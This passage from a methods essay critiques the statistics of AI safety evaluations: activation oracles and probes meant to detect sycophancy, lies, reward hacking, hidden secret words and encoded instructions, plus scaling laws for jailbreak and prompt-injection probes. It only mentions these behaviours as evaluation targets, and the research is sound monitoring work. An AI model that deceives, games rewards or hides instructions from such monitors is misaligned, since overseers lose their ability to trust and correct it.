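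That would be a poor reason to discard the reward-hacking result. It is the noisiest of the five, but also the only evidence that the observer data can help an oracle on any task. An outlying task may be the most informative one, so the purpose of leaving it out is to learn how much the overall result depends on it.

The study's main comparison looks better under the same test. The baseline is honesty training, which teaches the assistant to be honest in general, and the best of its nine settings reached an average AUROC of 0.864. The observer beats it by 0.051 on sycophancy, 0.034 on harm-pressure lies, 0.027 on reward hacking, 0.017 on WeirdChat and 0.087 on value leakage. The average lead is 0.043, with a 95% interval from 0.009 to 0.077, and no single evaluation accounts for it. The researchers chose the baseline's setting using these same five evaluations, so the comparison favours the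 baseline if anything. The prediction interval still runs from −0.04 to +0.13, so the observer could score below the baseline on a sixth evaluation.

The observer's lead is far more fragile against a stronger version of the baseline. When the researchers added a prompt asking the honesty-trained model to answer through an "honest" channel, its average rose to 0.884. The observer's average is still 0.023 higher, but only because it leads by 0.123 on value leakage. It trails or ties on three of the other four evaluations, and without value leakage the prompted baseline is ahead by 0.0015. The researchers left the prompt out of their main comparison to keep the query formats simple and consistent across methods, which is reasonable. But a claim that the observer is better than the best honesty training would depend on value leakage, an evaluation built from nine estimation questions.

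### Partial pooling

Leaving a task out gives it a weight of zero. Taking its result at face value ignores the fact that some of it is noise. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each task's result towards the average, and moves noisy results further:

estimate = average + w × (measured result − average)

w = between-task variance / (between-task variance + noise variance)

Suppose one task in the imaginary study has a measured gain of 0.15, when the average is 0.03. The more extreme a noisy result is, the more likely it is to be partly luck, so the estimate of the task's true gain is closer to the average. With 200 items, w is 0.0025/0.0041, or 0.61, and the estimate is 0.10. With 40 items, the noise variance is five times as large, w falls to 0.24, and the estimate is 0.06.

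Pooling applied to the two oracles, with an assumed between-task spread of 0.10, would lower the reward-hacking gain from 0.142 to between 0.07 and 0.10. The loss on WeirdChat would barely change, because that evaluation has many more items. After pooling, there would still be a gain on one task and a loss on the other, but the gap between them would be smaller.

A hierarchical model does this for all tasks at once and estimates the spread from the data. The mixed models in NIST's report are one kind. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian version from the UK AI Security Institute and provides software for it. The analyst arranges the data in levels, such as repeated answers within questions, questions within benchmarks and benchmarks within domains, and states in advance, as a prior distribution, how large the variation at each level is likely to be. The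 software then draws thousands of combinations of parameter values that are plausible given the prior and the data, and the spread of those draws gives the uncertainty at every level.

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated accuracy was 0.47 on coding and 0.84 on reasoning. The average over all questions is 0.78, which is close to the reasoning score only because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is instead midway between the two domain scores.

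Part of their case against conventional methods is unconvincing. They argue that a t-test would need equal numbers of questions in the two domains, which would force an analyst to discard or invent data. Only a paired t-test needs equal numbers, and coding questions are not paired with reasoning questions, so the ordinary unpaired test would work. I also doubt their rule that two models perform equivalently if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A badly measured model has a wide interval that can contain almost any result, so two models can satisfy the rule simply because there is too little data on one of them.

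The more serious difficulty for small safety studies is the prior. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior puts about 95% of its probability on a spread between domains of less than 0.2 in log-odds, but the two domains were about 1.8 apart. Thousands of questions per domain can correct each domain's own score, but two domains can do little to correct the estimate of the spread, and any prediction for a third domain depends on that estimate. Five tasks are better than two but have the same weakness. Luettgau and colleagues answer the general objection to priors by noting that a prior is stated openly, so others can criticise it, and they recommend checking in advance that it implies plausible results. A team with few tasks should also repeat the analysis with a wider prior and report whether the conclusion survives.

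*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three alternatives: ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap over items and a bootstrap over whole clusters. The methods that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased estimates. The cluster bootstrap allowed for grouping, but its estimate of how much reasoning effort helps was four times as sensitive to the amount of data as the hierarchical model's. Stability is an advantage when agentic tests are expensive, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a strong prior keeps even a wrong estimate stable.

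The *evalstats* library, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), uses conventional intervals instead of Bayesian methods. Its developers accept, though, that Bayesian methods are more principled for small studies and produce the kind of probability statement that people wrongly read into a confidence interval. For five tasks, I would start with the list of differences and a t-interval, because a reader can check both by hand. A hierarchical model becomes more valuable when tasks have very different numbers of items or fall into groups.

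### Related tasks and the choice of weights

Tasks that resemble each other provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. The effective number of tasks is the actual number divided by the factor by which the correlation raises the variance of the average gain. For ten families of three with a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 2, so the 30 tasks are equivalent to 15 independent ones. The effective number can fall much further if all the tasks have something in common, for example because they all involve monitoring the same language model. With a correlation of 0.2 among all 30, it is 4.4, and adding more tasks of the same kind could never raise it above five. Researchers can't detect such a correlation from the study alone, because a benefit shared by every task looks like part of the average gain. Only tests with a different monitored model could reveal it.

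Groups within a study are easier to deal with. Llewellyn and Gray's *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* groups test prompts automatically, using numerical representations of their meaning, and adds the groups to a hierarchical model. On tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, this reduced the average error of the performance estimates by 4% to 73%. A team with a few dozen tasks can group them by hand and should publish the groups.

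Tasks may also overlap more than their names suggest. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyses the answers of 192 language models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Between 1% and 3% of the questions were enough to predict the models' performance on the original tests, so most of the questions add little information about how the models compare. Finding out whether a safety predictor's gains overlap as much would take results from many predictors on many tasks.

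Even with the grouping settled, the average depends on the weights. For the two oracles, using the original numbers of items, some defensible choices give:

| Weights | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Equal for each evaluation | −0.032 |
| In proportion to the number of items | −0.074 |
| From partial pooling, with a between-task spread of 0.10 | −0.041 |
| Half on reward hacking, the rest shared equally | +0.033 |

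Weighting by items gives sycophancy 64% of the weight in the average, only because sycophancy items were easy to produce. Partial pooling gives nearly equal weights, with a little less for the noisy reward-hacking test, because the differences between tasks are larger here than the noise within them. The weights in the last row would suit a company that mainly runs coding agents, and they reverse the conclusion. That company's weights and equal weights apply to different uses, so there is no statistical basis for choosing between them.

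Weighting tasks equally also depends on what counts as one task. It isn't clear how the study combines the two parts of WeirdChat. On the retrained assistant, the existing oracle had an AUROC of 0.854 for false claims to have run code and at least 0.996 for false claims to be human. A plain average would be about 0.93, but the comparison of the two mixes uses 0.856. Since WeirdChat contributes the largest loss in that comparison, how the study combines its parts matters as much as which interval it uses.

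### In defence of hand-picked tasks

Safety researchers can object that this holds them to a standard designed for random samples. They chose their tasks deliberately, to cover different behaviours, settings and ways of labelling. A random draw from existing tasks might contain ten versions of the same sycophancy test. They argue that a predictor's improvement on tasks with little in common is better evidence of a general benefit than the same improvement on similar tasks.

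I think the argument is right. Suppose more data has no general benefit, but some irrelevant quirk of the data has a 50% chance of improving any given kind of task. If the five test tasks are versions of one task, the quirk helps either all of them or none, so all five improve half the time. If they are unrelated, all five improve only 1 time in 32. The average gain and the number of items could be the same in both cases, but improvement across the varied set would still rule out far more alternative explanations.

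Using varied evaluations also widens the intervals, which can make a careful study look worse than a narrow one. If the researchers had compared the two oracles on five similar sycophancy tests, with differences close to the −0.066 they found, they would have had a narrow interval and a clear result against the observer data. They would have seen no sign that the data might help with reward hacking. The five varied evaluations address a broader question, so the widths of the two intervals aren't comparable.

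The defence works only if the gains are consistent across evaluations. It holds for the comparison between the observer and plain honesty training, where the observer led on all five evaluations, from everyday dilemmas to coding. It doesn't support the verdict on the two oracles, because those results were inconsistent across evaluations.

Who picked the tasks, and why, also matters. A team that knows its method well may unintentionally choose kinds of misbehaviour on which the method works. Tasks on different subjects can also be alike in ways that matter more than subject. All five evaluations use transcripts from versions of a single model, Qwen3.6-27B, which wrote its answers without reasoning first. A gain that depended on some peculiarity of that model could appear on all five, even though their subjects are as different as giraffe spots and software tests.

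## More data or more varied data in activation oracles

In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues wrote that activation oracles can improve "simply by scaling training data quantity and diversity". Quantity and diversity are separate causes. A script can produce more examples of some existing kinds with almost no extra work, while a new kind of example takes thought and often new labels. Steinhardt's plan for an oversight model calls for a training corpus that is both large and diverse, so anyone who carries it out has to divide resources between the two.

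### How an activation oracle learns

An activation oracle usually starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read. Training adds a small set of adjustable weights and leaves the original ones alone. For each example, the training software runs the original model on some text, copies activations from one of three layers (a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the model), and adds them to the oracle's own activations after its second layer. If v is a copied activation, h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder token, and |h| is the length of h, the new activation is:

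h + |h| × v/|v|

This gives the copied activation the same length as the one it is added to, so activations from different layers have equal strength. The oracle then answers a question about them, and training makes the correct answer more probable.

Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds:

| Data type | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Answer questions about the assistant's instructions, such as what tone it should take |
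| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no about a text, such as whether a statement is true |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Predict the words just before or after the copied activations |

Context prediction needs no labels, so its examples can come from any text. The classification examples come from seven existing datasets, with 48,000 from each. Training on all the data took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. The other two models were Gemma-2-9B and Claude Haiku 3.5.

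The tests were deliberately unlike the training, which used activations only from the original models. Several tests used copies that the researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. On the secret-word task, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On recovering a hidden, encoded instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of four auditing tasks.

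### Ten wins out of twelve

Karvonen and colleagues compared the untrained model with versions trained on system-prompt questions alone, on those questions plus classification, and on the full mixture. Across twelve pairs of a model and an evaluation, the full mixture scored best in ten and was within the margin of error of the best version in the other two.

If the three trained versions were equally good, each would win a given pair one time in three. The chance that the full mixture would then win at least ten of twelve is 289/3¹², or about 0.0005. The numerator is the total number of ways to lose two pairs (66 × 4), one pair (12 × 2) or none (1).

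This probability overstates the evidence, partly because the version trained on system-prompt questions may perform poorly. If it never wins, only the other two versions can, so the full mixture should win half the pairs by chance. The probability of it winning ten or more is then 0.019.

The twelve pairs are also related. Each model has one full-mixture oracle, so a lucky training run would help in every pair that includes that model. The three open-weight models share their training examples, and several evaluations appear in more than one pair. There are three pairs per model on average, and if results for the same model have a correlation of 0.5, the twelve pairs are worth about six independent ones. Five wins out of six is the same proportion as ten out of twelve, but much weaker evidence:

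| Assumption about the pairs | Wins | Three equal rivals | Two equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10 of 12 | 0.0005 | 0.019 |
| Worth six independent pairs | 5 of 6 | 0.018 | 0.11 |

The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, and the calculation ignores what the models have in common. The count is still evidence for the full mixture, but a reader who saw only the first probability would be far too confident.

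Counting wins also ignores their size, so a pair that is nearly tied counts as much as one with a clear gain. On PersonaQA, which tests whether an oracle can recover facts about fictional people, average accuracy for the open-weight models rose from about 5% without training to 14% with the full mixture. Claude Haiku 3.5's oracles scored around 35%, but all versions were within error of each other.

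Some of the full mixture's advantage may come from the choice of learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). Karvonen and colleagues tried six rates on Gemma, compared the results on four of the evaluations, and chose one rate for all their main experiments on the open-weight models. The full mixture did about equally well at every rate but the highest. The version trained on system-prompt questions reached 91% on a test about the user's gender at its best rate, but only 65% at the next best. Because the team used these four evaluations to choose the rate, the evaluations were not strictly held out. For Claude, the team chose the rate with other tests.

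How researchers query an oracle can matter as much as its training data. On the secret-word task, the oracle trained only on system-prompt questions scored 4.4% when given activations from the whole prompt and 21.6% when given those from a single well-chosen token. The second score is about what the oracle trained on the full mixture, with nearly 16 times as many examples, achieved on the whole prompt.

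### Why amount and variety rose together

The three trained versions used 64,000 examples of one type of data, 400,000 of two types, and 1,000,000 of three types. Each step added both more examples and a new type, so we can't tell from the ten wins which helped.

Karvonen and colleagues recognised this and ran a further experiment on Qwen3-8B, which they describe as partially separating the two. They trained one oracle on 400,000 examples without context prediction, another on 400,000 examples of all three types, and a third on the full million. This fills three of the four cells in a simple design:

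| | 400,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Without context prediction | tested | not tested |
| With context prediction | better on most measures | best overall |

The comparison in the left column holds the number of examples fixed. Context prediction made up 60% of the mixed set, so the number of question-and-answer examples fell from 400,000 to 160,000, and the oracle still improved on most measures. More variety could explain this, but context prediction may also be a better task than the ones it replaced. In that case, an oracle trained on context prediction alone might have done just as well. The experiment didn't include that run, which would take about four GPU-hours. The two sets may also differ in their number of tokens, because the experiment matched only the number of examples.

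The same comparison hints that adding another 240,000 question-and-answer examples might have brought little benefit, although nobody tested this. Removing 240,000 such examples did so little damage that another type of data more than made up for it.

Comparing the two mixed sets tests the effect of data quantity more cleanly, because the proportions stay the same while the number of examples rises 2.5-fold. The result supports the claim that more data of this mixture helped this model on these evaluations. But two sizes are too few to show the shape of a scaling curve, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs that would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

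Qwen3-8B was also a favourable choice, because the full mixture improved results much more on its tests than on the secret-keeping tests for Gemma and Llama. On those tests, training on system-prompt questions alone was already competitive with earlier methods. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the value of added diversity depends on the model and the task. The value of added examples may too, but they varied the number of examples separately on only one model.

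### A design that would separate them

A better experiment would change the amount and variety of data independently and choose the data sources at random. The December data already contains nine sources (the system-prompt questions, seven classification datasets and context prediction), each with at least 48,000 examples. Researchers could train oracles on 3,000, 12,000 or 48,000 examples drawn from one, three or nine sources. They would run each of the nine combinations four times, with a new random choice of sources each time, for a total of 36 training runs.

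Random choice matters because otherwise variety gets credit for whichever source happens to come last. In the December experiments, context prediction was always the last addition. If it appears in some single-source runs and is absent from some three-source runs, an analyst can estimate its own contribution. A simple model would be:

score = baseline + a × log(examples) + b × log(sources) + average effect of the sources used + noise

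Here a is the benefit of more data, and b is the benefit of variety beyond what the individual sources contribute. An extra term could let the benefit of variety grow with the amount of data. The nine-source runs all use the same sources, so their four repeats show how much results vary when only the sampled examples and training randomness change.

The 36 runs would use 756,000 examples, fewer than one run on the full mixture. At the speed reported for Qwen3-8B, training would take about eight GPU-hours, not counting evaluation, so a team could repeat the runs on other models. The team could also train on some of the smaller sets for as many steps as the larger ones, repeating examples, to separate the effect of new data from the effect of more training.

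The existing data limits the design. All seven classification datasets consist of yes-or-no questions about a text, so the nine sources represent only three kinds of task. The largest runs would also be about a twentieth the size of the full mixture. Results at this scale could show whether variety has an effect of its own, but a claim about a million examples would need more sources with far more examples in each.

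### When the answer is in the text

The December results came from tests on which the oracles had at least some success. In March 2026, other researchers published results for the released Qwen3 oracles on tasks closer to safety work. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the later conference version, reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles confidently made things up when the researchers pushed for specifics.

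It attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text near an activation and answers from that text. Context prediction trains this skill. If a model has just written about modular arithmetic and the oracle reports that the model is unsure about the topic, the oracle may have recovered only the words, which a transcript monitor could read without using activations.

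Text inversion is a particular problem for a scaling claim because extra context-prediction data should make oracles better at it. If the answers to 60% of a test's questions can be found in nearby text, an oracle that goes from reconstructing half of those passages to reconstructing all of them gains 30 percentage points without getting better at reading anything that isn't in the text. The rise with data would be real, but it would not support a claim about detecting hidden behaviour.

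On three tasks where text inversion cannot help, the oracles were at or near chance:

- **Arithmetic.** The oracle had to predict the model's answer before the model wrote any of it. It gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem.
- **Sycophancy.** The model changed its answer to suit the user, then justified it without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably tell this reasoning from honest reasoning.
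- **Missing information.** The model worked on a puzzle that lacked a key fact. The oracle could not identify the source of the confusion.

The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to revise its reasoning, but when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning, they found that the correct answers mostly restated nearby keywords. A second confound is that an oracle is itself a capable language model, so it may answer from its own knowledge. This knowledge dominated when the researchers asked about topics that Chinese models censor. They recommend that future evaluations include tasks that control for text inversion and a check in which the oracle answers without any activations.

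These failures are compatible with the December trend, because the March study tested finished oracles and did not test whether more data would have helped. The failures are relevant to whether the twelve pairs represent safety tasks in general. They show that the good results in December did not carry over to some important cases, though three tasks chosen to be hard can't show how often oracles fail.

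PersonaQA is the best evidence for the December claim, because neither confound explains its results well. Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people and shuffled their attributes, so that a name gave no clue to a favourite food or sport. They fine-tuned a model on these facts, gave it only a name, and passed the activations to an oracle that had never seen the biographies. The oracle therefore couldn't recover the fact from the text or know it already. Accuracy was low at 14%, but the rise from 5% suggests that training helped the open-weight oracles read something beyond the text. The held-out classification tests are weaker evidence of this, because an oracle that has reconstructed the text can easily answer many of the questions.

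The sycophancy failure is less certain than it first seemed. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, and concluded that the March result was largely an artefact of calibration. On a similar sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing, but an AUROC of 0.83. It usually scored sycophantic reasoning higher than honest reasoning, but almost never high enough to answer "Yes".

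The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the March test also produced an AUROC, which was 0.60 over the whole response. That test used only ten sycophantic and ten ordinary cases, so the standard error is about 0.13 and the 95% interval, roughly 0.35 to 0.85, includes the later figure. The small sample may explain more of the disagreement.

### Better data in the same amount

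Bauer and colleagues then tried to improve the training data. They argue that the system-prompt questions encourage vague answers and guessing, because activations often don't contain the requested detail. They replaced these questions with ones based on the target model's own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cuts the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the activations at the cut. This rewards the oracle for detecting where the model's reasoning is heading before the text states it.

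They tested the change on AObench, a suite of eleven evaluations they built for the purpose. Some of the tests measure vagueness and invented details. Another gives the oracle activations from identical words in different contexts and checks whether its answers change, as they should if the oracle uses more than the words. They adjust the overall score for chance, so guessing scores zero.

Every oracle in their main comparisons trained on 50 million tokens. With that total fixed, the results were:

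| Training recipe | Average AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| Original, with context prediction on the model's own reasoning | 0.274 |
| Original, with the new question dataset | 0.310 |
| All changes combined | 0.435 |

The combined recipe also reads five neighbouring layers at once and adds the activations at greater strength. Neither change involves data, so the rows with a single change are more useful here. Replacing one question dataset with another raised the score by 0.066 while the number of tokens stayed fixed. The oracle improved because the new questions suited the task better, without more data or an additional type of data.

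The December experiments did not separate this third possibility, suitability, from variety. A new dataset can help because it differs from the rest of the mixture or because it is good on its own. If the gain comes from suitability, a team might do better to replace its worst dataset than to add another.

The error bars come from three training runs per recipe and show how much the average would vary with other random seeds. They don't reflect differences among the eleven evaluations, although Bauer and colleagues report that most evaluations improved and no single one accounted for the result. The team also used AObench to choose layers and the injection strength, so it is not strictly a held-out test. Several AObench tests concern a model's reasoning, which is also the source of the new training questions, so the new data had an advantage.

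Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal and the gains in ease of use as substantial. In the post version of *Building Better Activation Oracles*, they express some doubts about their evaluations. The full paper reports a further improvement from reading several layers, but the conference abstract describes multi-layer oracles as a preliminary negative result, with lower training loss and no substantial improvement on the evaluations.

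Their most worrying finding for the claim about amount concerns context prediction. Its training loss, which measures how badly the oracle predicts the words, follows a very strong scaling law. But they warn that an oracle may be fitting surface patterns in the text, so falling loss need not mean better evaluation scores. Context prediction is the easiest type of data in the December mixture to scale, because it is the only one researchers can produce without limit, but a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that scaling it will produce a better oracle.

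They also tried a version of the no-activation check, training a model that received the preceding text instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran the check only once, early in the project, and do not regard it as strong evidence. If the result held up across tasks, more data could still improve oracles, but the oracles would have little advantage over transcript monitors.

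### Larger models and a different objective

A later paper, *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*, which Transluce's *Research* page dates to August 20, 2026, concerns model size rather than training data. Success with a very large model would show that the method still works at that scale. Because model size and training data are separate causes, it would not by itself show that more training examples make an oracle better.

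A recipe by Choi and colleagues (2026), probably from the same project, shows how far practice has moved from the original mixture. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* used this recipe to train its oracle with the existing data mix, the one whose results varied widely across five evaluations. Training runs for 4,500 steps of 64 examples each, a total of 288,000, which is less than a third of the December total. Questions about the user make up 37.5% of the data, context prediction another 37.5%, and predictions of the model's own responses and reasoning the other 25%. The oracle also reads every layer. Because so much changed at once, comparing its scores with the December ones could not isolate the effect of using fewer examples.

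A different objective may eventually replace context prediction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. On three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative over training. This method needs no labels either, so researchers can scale it easily, and Bauer and colleagues expect it to be a better first stage for training oracles. But longer training adds both new data and more optimisation, so the improvement does not directly test the effect of more data either.

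### Which part of the claim survived

The best-supported claim is that the composition of the training data matters. Two research teams changed what the data contained while keeping its amount roughly fixed, and both saw improvement. Both used small open-weight models and evaluations that the researchers helped choose, so the size of the benefit for other models and evaluations is uncertain.

The case for variety itself is weaker. Adding context prediction helped in December, but no one has shown that a mixture outperforms its best single data type given the same amount of data. Bauer and colleagues improved the data by substitution, which casts doubt on whether the number of data types is what matters.

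The only direct evidence on the amount of data is still the single 2.5-fold comparison on Qwen3-8B. Bauer and colleagues add that most of the improvement on their evaluations came within the first 10% of training. Returns may diminish quickly, but a steady logarithmic trend would produce the same pattern. If a score starts rising at a thousandth of the full amount of data and gains equally with each tenfold increase, two-thirds of the gain will have come by the 10% mark. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to train separate oracles on several amounts of data, keeping the mixture fixed.

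The word "simply" has held up worst, because the June results depended on which questions the oracle learned from, which layers it read and how strongly the researchers injected the activations. Bauer and colleagues think more conversational data, "both in amount and kind", could still improve results, but they have only tested changing the kind of data.

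## Fitting a scaling law and testing it on new models

The activation-oracle experiment compared two training-set sizes, which is enough to show that more data helped but not how much the next tenfold increase would add. A scaling law answers that with a formula. It has a functional form, which is the general shape of the curve, and constants, which researchers estimate from their measurements. A common form is the power law:

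error = a × (amount of data)^(−b)

The constant a sets the level of the error, and b sets how steeply it falls. If b is 0.3, each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^(−0.3), or 0.81, from any starting point. The formula gives a specific error for a training set that nobody has tried, so a later result can show that it is wrong, whereas almost any later result would fit the claim that performance rises with data.

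### A plateau that comes from the measure

AUROC can't exceed 1, so steady progress can look like a slowdown. Suppose a probe's error, 1 − AUROC, halves with each tenfold increase in labels:

| Labels | Error | AUROC | Rise in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.80 | |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 0.975 | 0.025 |

Wu and Wei found that probe error fell across the seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from 0.18 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 for the one with 72 billion. The AUROCs seem to level off towards a ceiling, but the errors lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

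The logarithmic graph can also mislead, since a fall in error from 0.02 to 0.01 looks as large on it as a fall from 0.2 to 0.1. But if the error has stopped falling, both graphs level off, so plotting the error on a logarithmic scale is a good check on an apparent plateau.

### Four points and several curves

A straight line and a flattening curve both fit the four average AUROCs in the imaginary study, as the second section showed. So do at least two other shapes:

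| Shape | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | Forecast for 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tenfold increase adds half as much as the last | 0.800 | 0.817 | 0.826 | 0.830 | 0.834 |
| Power law for the error | 0.800 | 0.811 | 0.821 | 0.830 | 0.856 |
| Each tenfold increase adds the same amount | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Each tenfold increase adds 1.5 times as much as the last | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.830 | 0.931 |

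All four stay within about one standard error of the measurements. The accelerating curve may look far-fetched, but any S-shaped curve starts that way.

Past research doesn't settle which shape to expect. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, reports that studies often favour a power law with an offset. But in one set of 86 cases where some formula fitted well, an exponential curve fitted best in 64 and a power law in 13. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Those that gave the number of data points per law used from four to several hundred, mostly fewer than 50. The survey found no consensus on how far beyond the data a law remains accurate.

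Even when researchers agree on the form of a scaling law, different constants can fit the same data equally well. The most common formula for language-model training has five constants and predicts a model's loss on text from the number of parameters and the amount of data. To fit the constants, researchers usually try a grid of starting values, improve each one step by step, and keep the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied this procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. They compared forecasts at 300 times the largest amount of compute in the data. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

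Some of that disagreement came from the procedure's failure to find the best fit. But on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the best possible fitting error still disagreed by a factor of about 75. The differences in loss are smaller than these ratios suggest, because at that scale it takes a lot of compute to change the loss slightly. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose an algorithm that divides the range of possible constants into boxes and calculates a lower bound on the fitting error in each. It discards boxes whose bound is too high compared with the best fit found so far, and splits the rest into smaller boxes. The result is a range that covers the forecasts from every near-best fit.

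### Two laws for safety probes

Wu and Wei had many more measurements than most studies of safety predictors. They built six tasks from pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label:

- **Truth judgement.** A factual statement is true or false.
- **Sycophancy.** The assistant agrees with a user whose claim is true or false.
- **Policy violation.** The same content appears with a policy clause that it breaks or with one that it doesn't.
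- **General harm.** A harmful request has a nearly identical harmless twin.
- **Jailbreak.** The same requests appear inside text that pressures the model to comply, or in a code such as rot13.
- **Prompt injection.** The same requests appear in data that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

Wu and Wei trained the two probe designs described earlier on 20 base models from five families, using ten training set sizes from 32 to a million labels and three training runs for each combination. Each task has 36,000 test items. If the items were independent, an AUROC of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.002. The real uncertainty is larger for truth judgement because its statements cover just 37 relations, such as birthplace or record label, though the relations in the test set were kept out of the training set.

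Their size law gives the error that a probe reaches with plenty of labels, where N is the monitored model's size in billions of parameters:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

For the larger probe on truth judgement with Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22, so doubling the model's size lowers the error by about 14%. The label law describes how the error falls from 0.5, which is guessing, towards that floor as the number of labels D grows:

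E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

B is 3,400 here. The last fraction is the remaining share of the distance to the floor, and it is one half when D = B/√N.

Take a model with 7.6 billion parameters and 10,000 labels:

1. The floor is 0.15 × 7.6^(−0.22), or 0.096.
2. The remaining share is 3,400 / (3,400 + 10,000 × 2.76), or 0.11.
3. The predicted error is 0.096 + 0.404 × 0.11, or 0.140, which is an AUROC of 0.86.

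The predicted error is 0.101 with 100,000 labels and 0.097 with a million. A team with 10,000 labels could therefore expect a useful gain from ten times as many, but almost nothing from another tenfold increase. According to the law, the plateau in this case is real, because the error itself stops falling. But the law's floor comes from the errors measured at a million labels, so the limited improvement beyond that point is an assumption of the law.

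This model's measured error fell to 0.20 at about 6,200 labels and to 0.15 at about 16,000. It was therefore still above 0.15 at 10,000 labels, so the calculation is too optimistic. Across all 70 combinations of Qwen2.5 model and label count on this task, the law's predictions are typically off by 0.030 and at worst by 0.115.

These measurements can distinguish between curve shapes that four points could not. Wu and Wei tried several formulas for the remaining share, fitting one constant per model. The formula they chose had a typical error of 0.017 on truth judgement, compared with 0.028 for an exponential curve and 0.065 for a logarithmic one. Among the formulas with one constant, it was the best in nine of ten combinations of task and model family.

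### Predicting a larger model

A good fit to existing data is weak evidence for a forecast, so Wu and Wei fitted the laws to the smallest models in a family, at least three at a time, and predicted the error of the next size up. They report recording each prediction before measuring the result. With the most labels available, the size law came within 0.02 of the measured error for 72% of the 72 predictions and within 0.05 for 97%. For comparison, a straight line of error against the logarithm of model size, drawn through the two largest models in the fit, came within 0.02 for 54%.

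Neighbouring models often have similar errors, so a law should also beat a forecast of no change. Wu and Wei compared the two by relative error, because a miss of 0.02 is large when the true error is 0.05. The law came within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, and the no-change forecast did so in 49%. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 8 to 39 percentage points.

The 72 predictions are far from independent. Forty-eight are for Qwen2.5, the only family with enough sizes for more than one prediction per task and probe, and the same small models are used in several of the fits. Sycophancy reuses the facts from truth judgement, while jailbreak and prompt injection reuse the requests from general harm. Wu and Wei acknowledge the problem and calculate their interval by resampling the 36 combinations of probe, task and family. This accounts for the overlapping fits but still treats jailbreak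 and prompt injection on the same model as independent. If the 72 predictions carried only as much information as 18 independent ones, the 95% interval for the 72% success rate would run from 49% to 88%, instead of 61% to 81%.

A longer extrapolation gives stronger evidence. When fitted to only the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, with at most 3 billion parameters, the size law predicted the errors of the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models to within 0.02 in 68% of 22 cases, compared with 23% for the no-change forecast. A power law drawn through just two of the small models reached 59%, so most of the improvement over the no-change forecast seems to come from the shape of the curve. Whole learning curves were harder to predict, with only 47% of 702 predictions for the next larger model falling within 0.02.

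A claim about training data requires extrapolating from fewer labels to more. Wu and Wei fitted the laws to Qwen2.5 results with up to 100,000 labels and predicted the error at a million. The predictions were within 0.02 of the actual error in 52% of 42 cases for the larger probe and 76% of 21 for the simpler one. The label law takes its floor from the largest number of labels in the fit, so it can predict almost no improvement beyond 100,000. Its success rate is therefore roughly the share of cases in which ten times as many labels made little difference. A team most needs a forecast when a probe is still improving, and the law would be a poor guide in that case.

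### More labels or a larger model

The laws can help with decisions even when their predictions are inaccurate. Suppose a team has 10,000 truth-judgement labels and wants an error of 0.13. The laws predict that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model needs 14,900 labels and the 14-billion-parameter model needs 7,230. If compute is measured as parameters times labels, the larger model needs about 5% less. It also needed less in the measurements, but the prediction for the smaller model was too optimistic, since its error was still about 0.15 with 16,000 labels.

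Wu and Wei tested 45 such decisions against four other rules:

| Rule | Cheaper option chosen, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| The probe laws | 33 |
| Switch to the larger model once the current learning curve has flattened | 26 |
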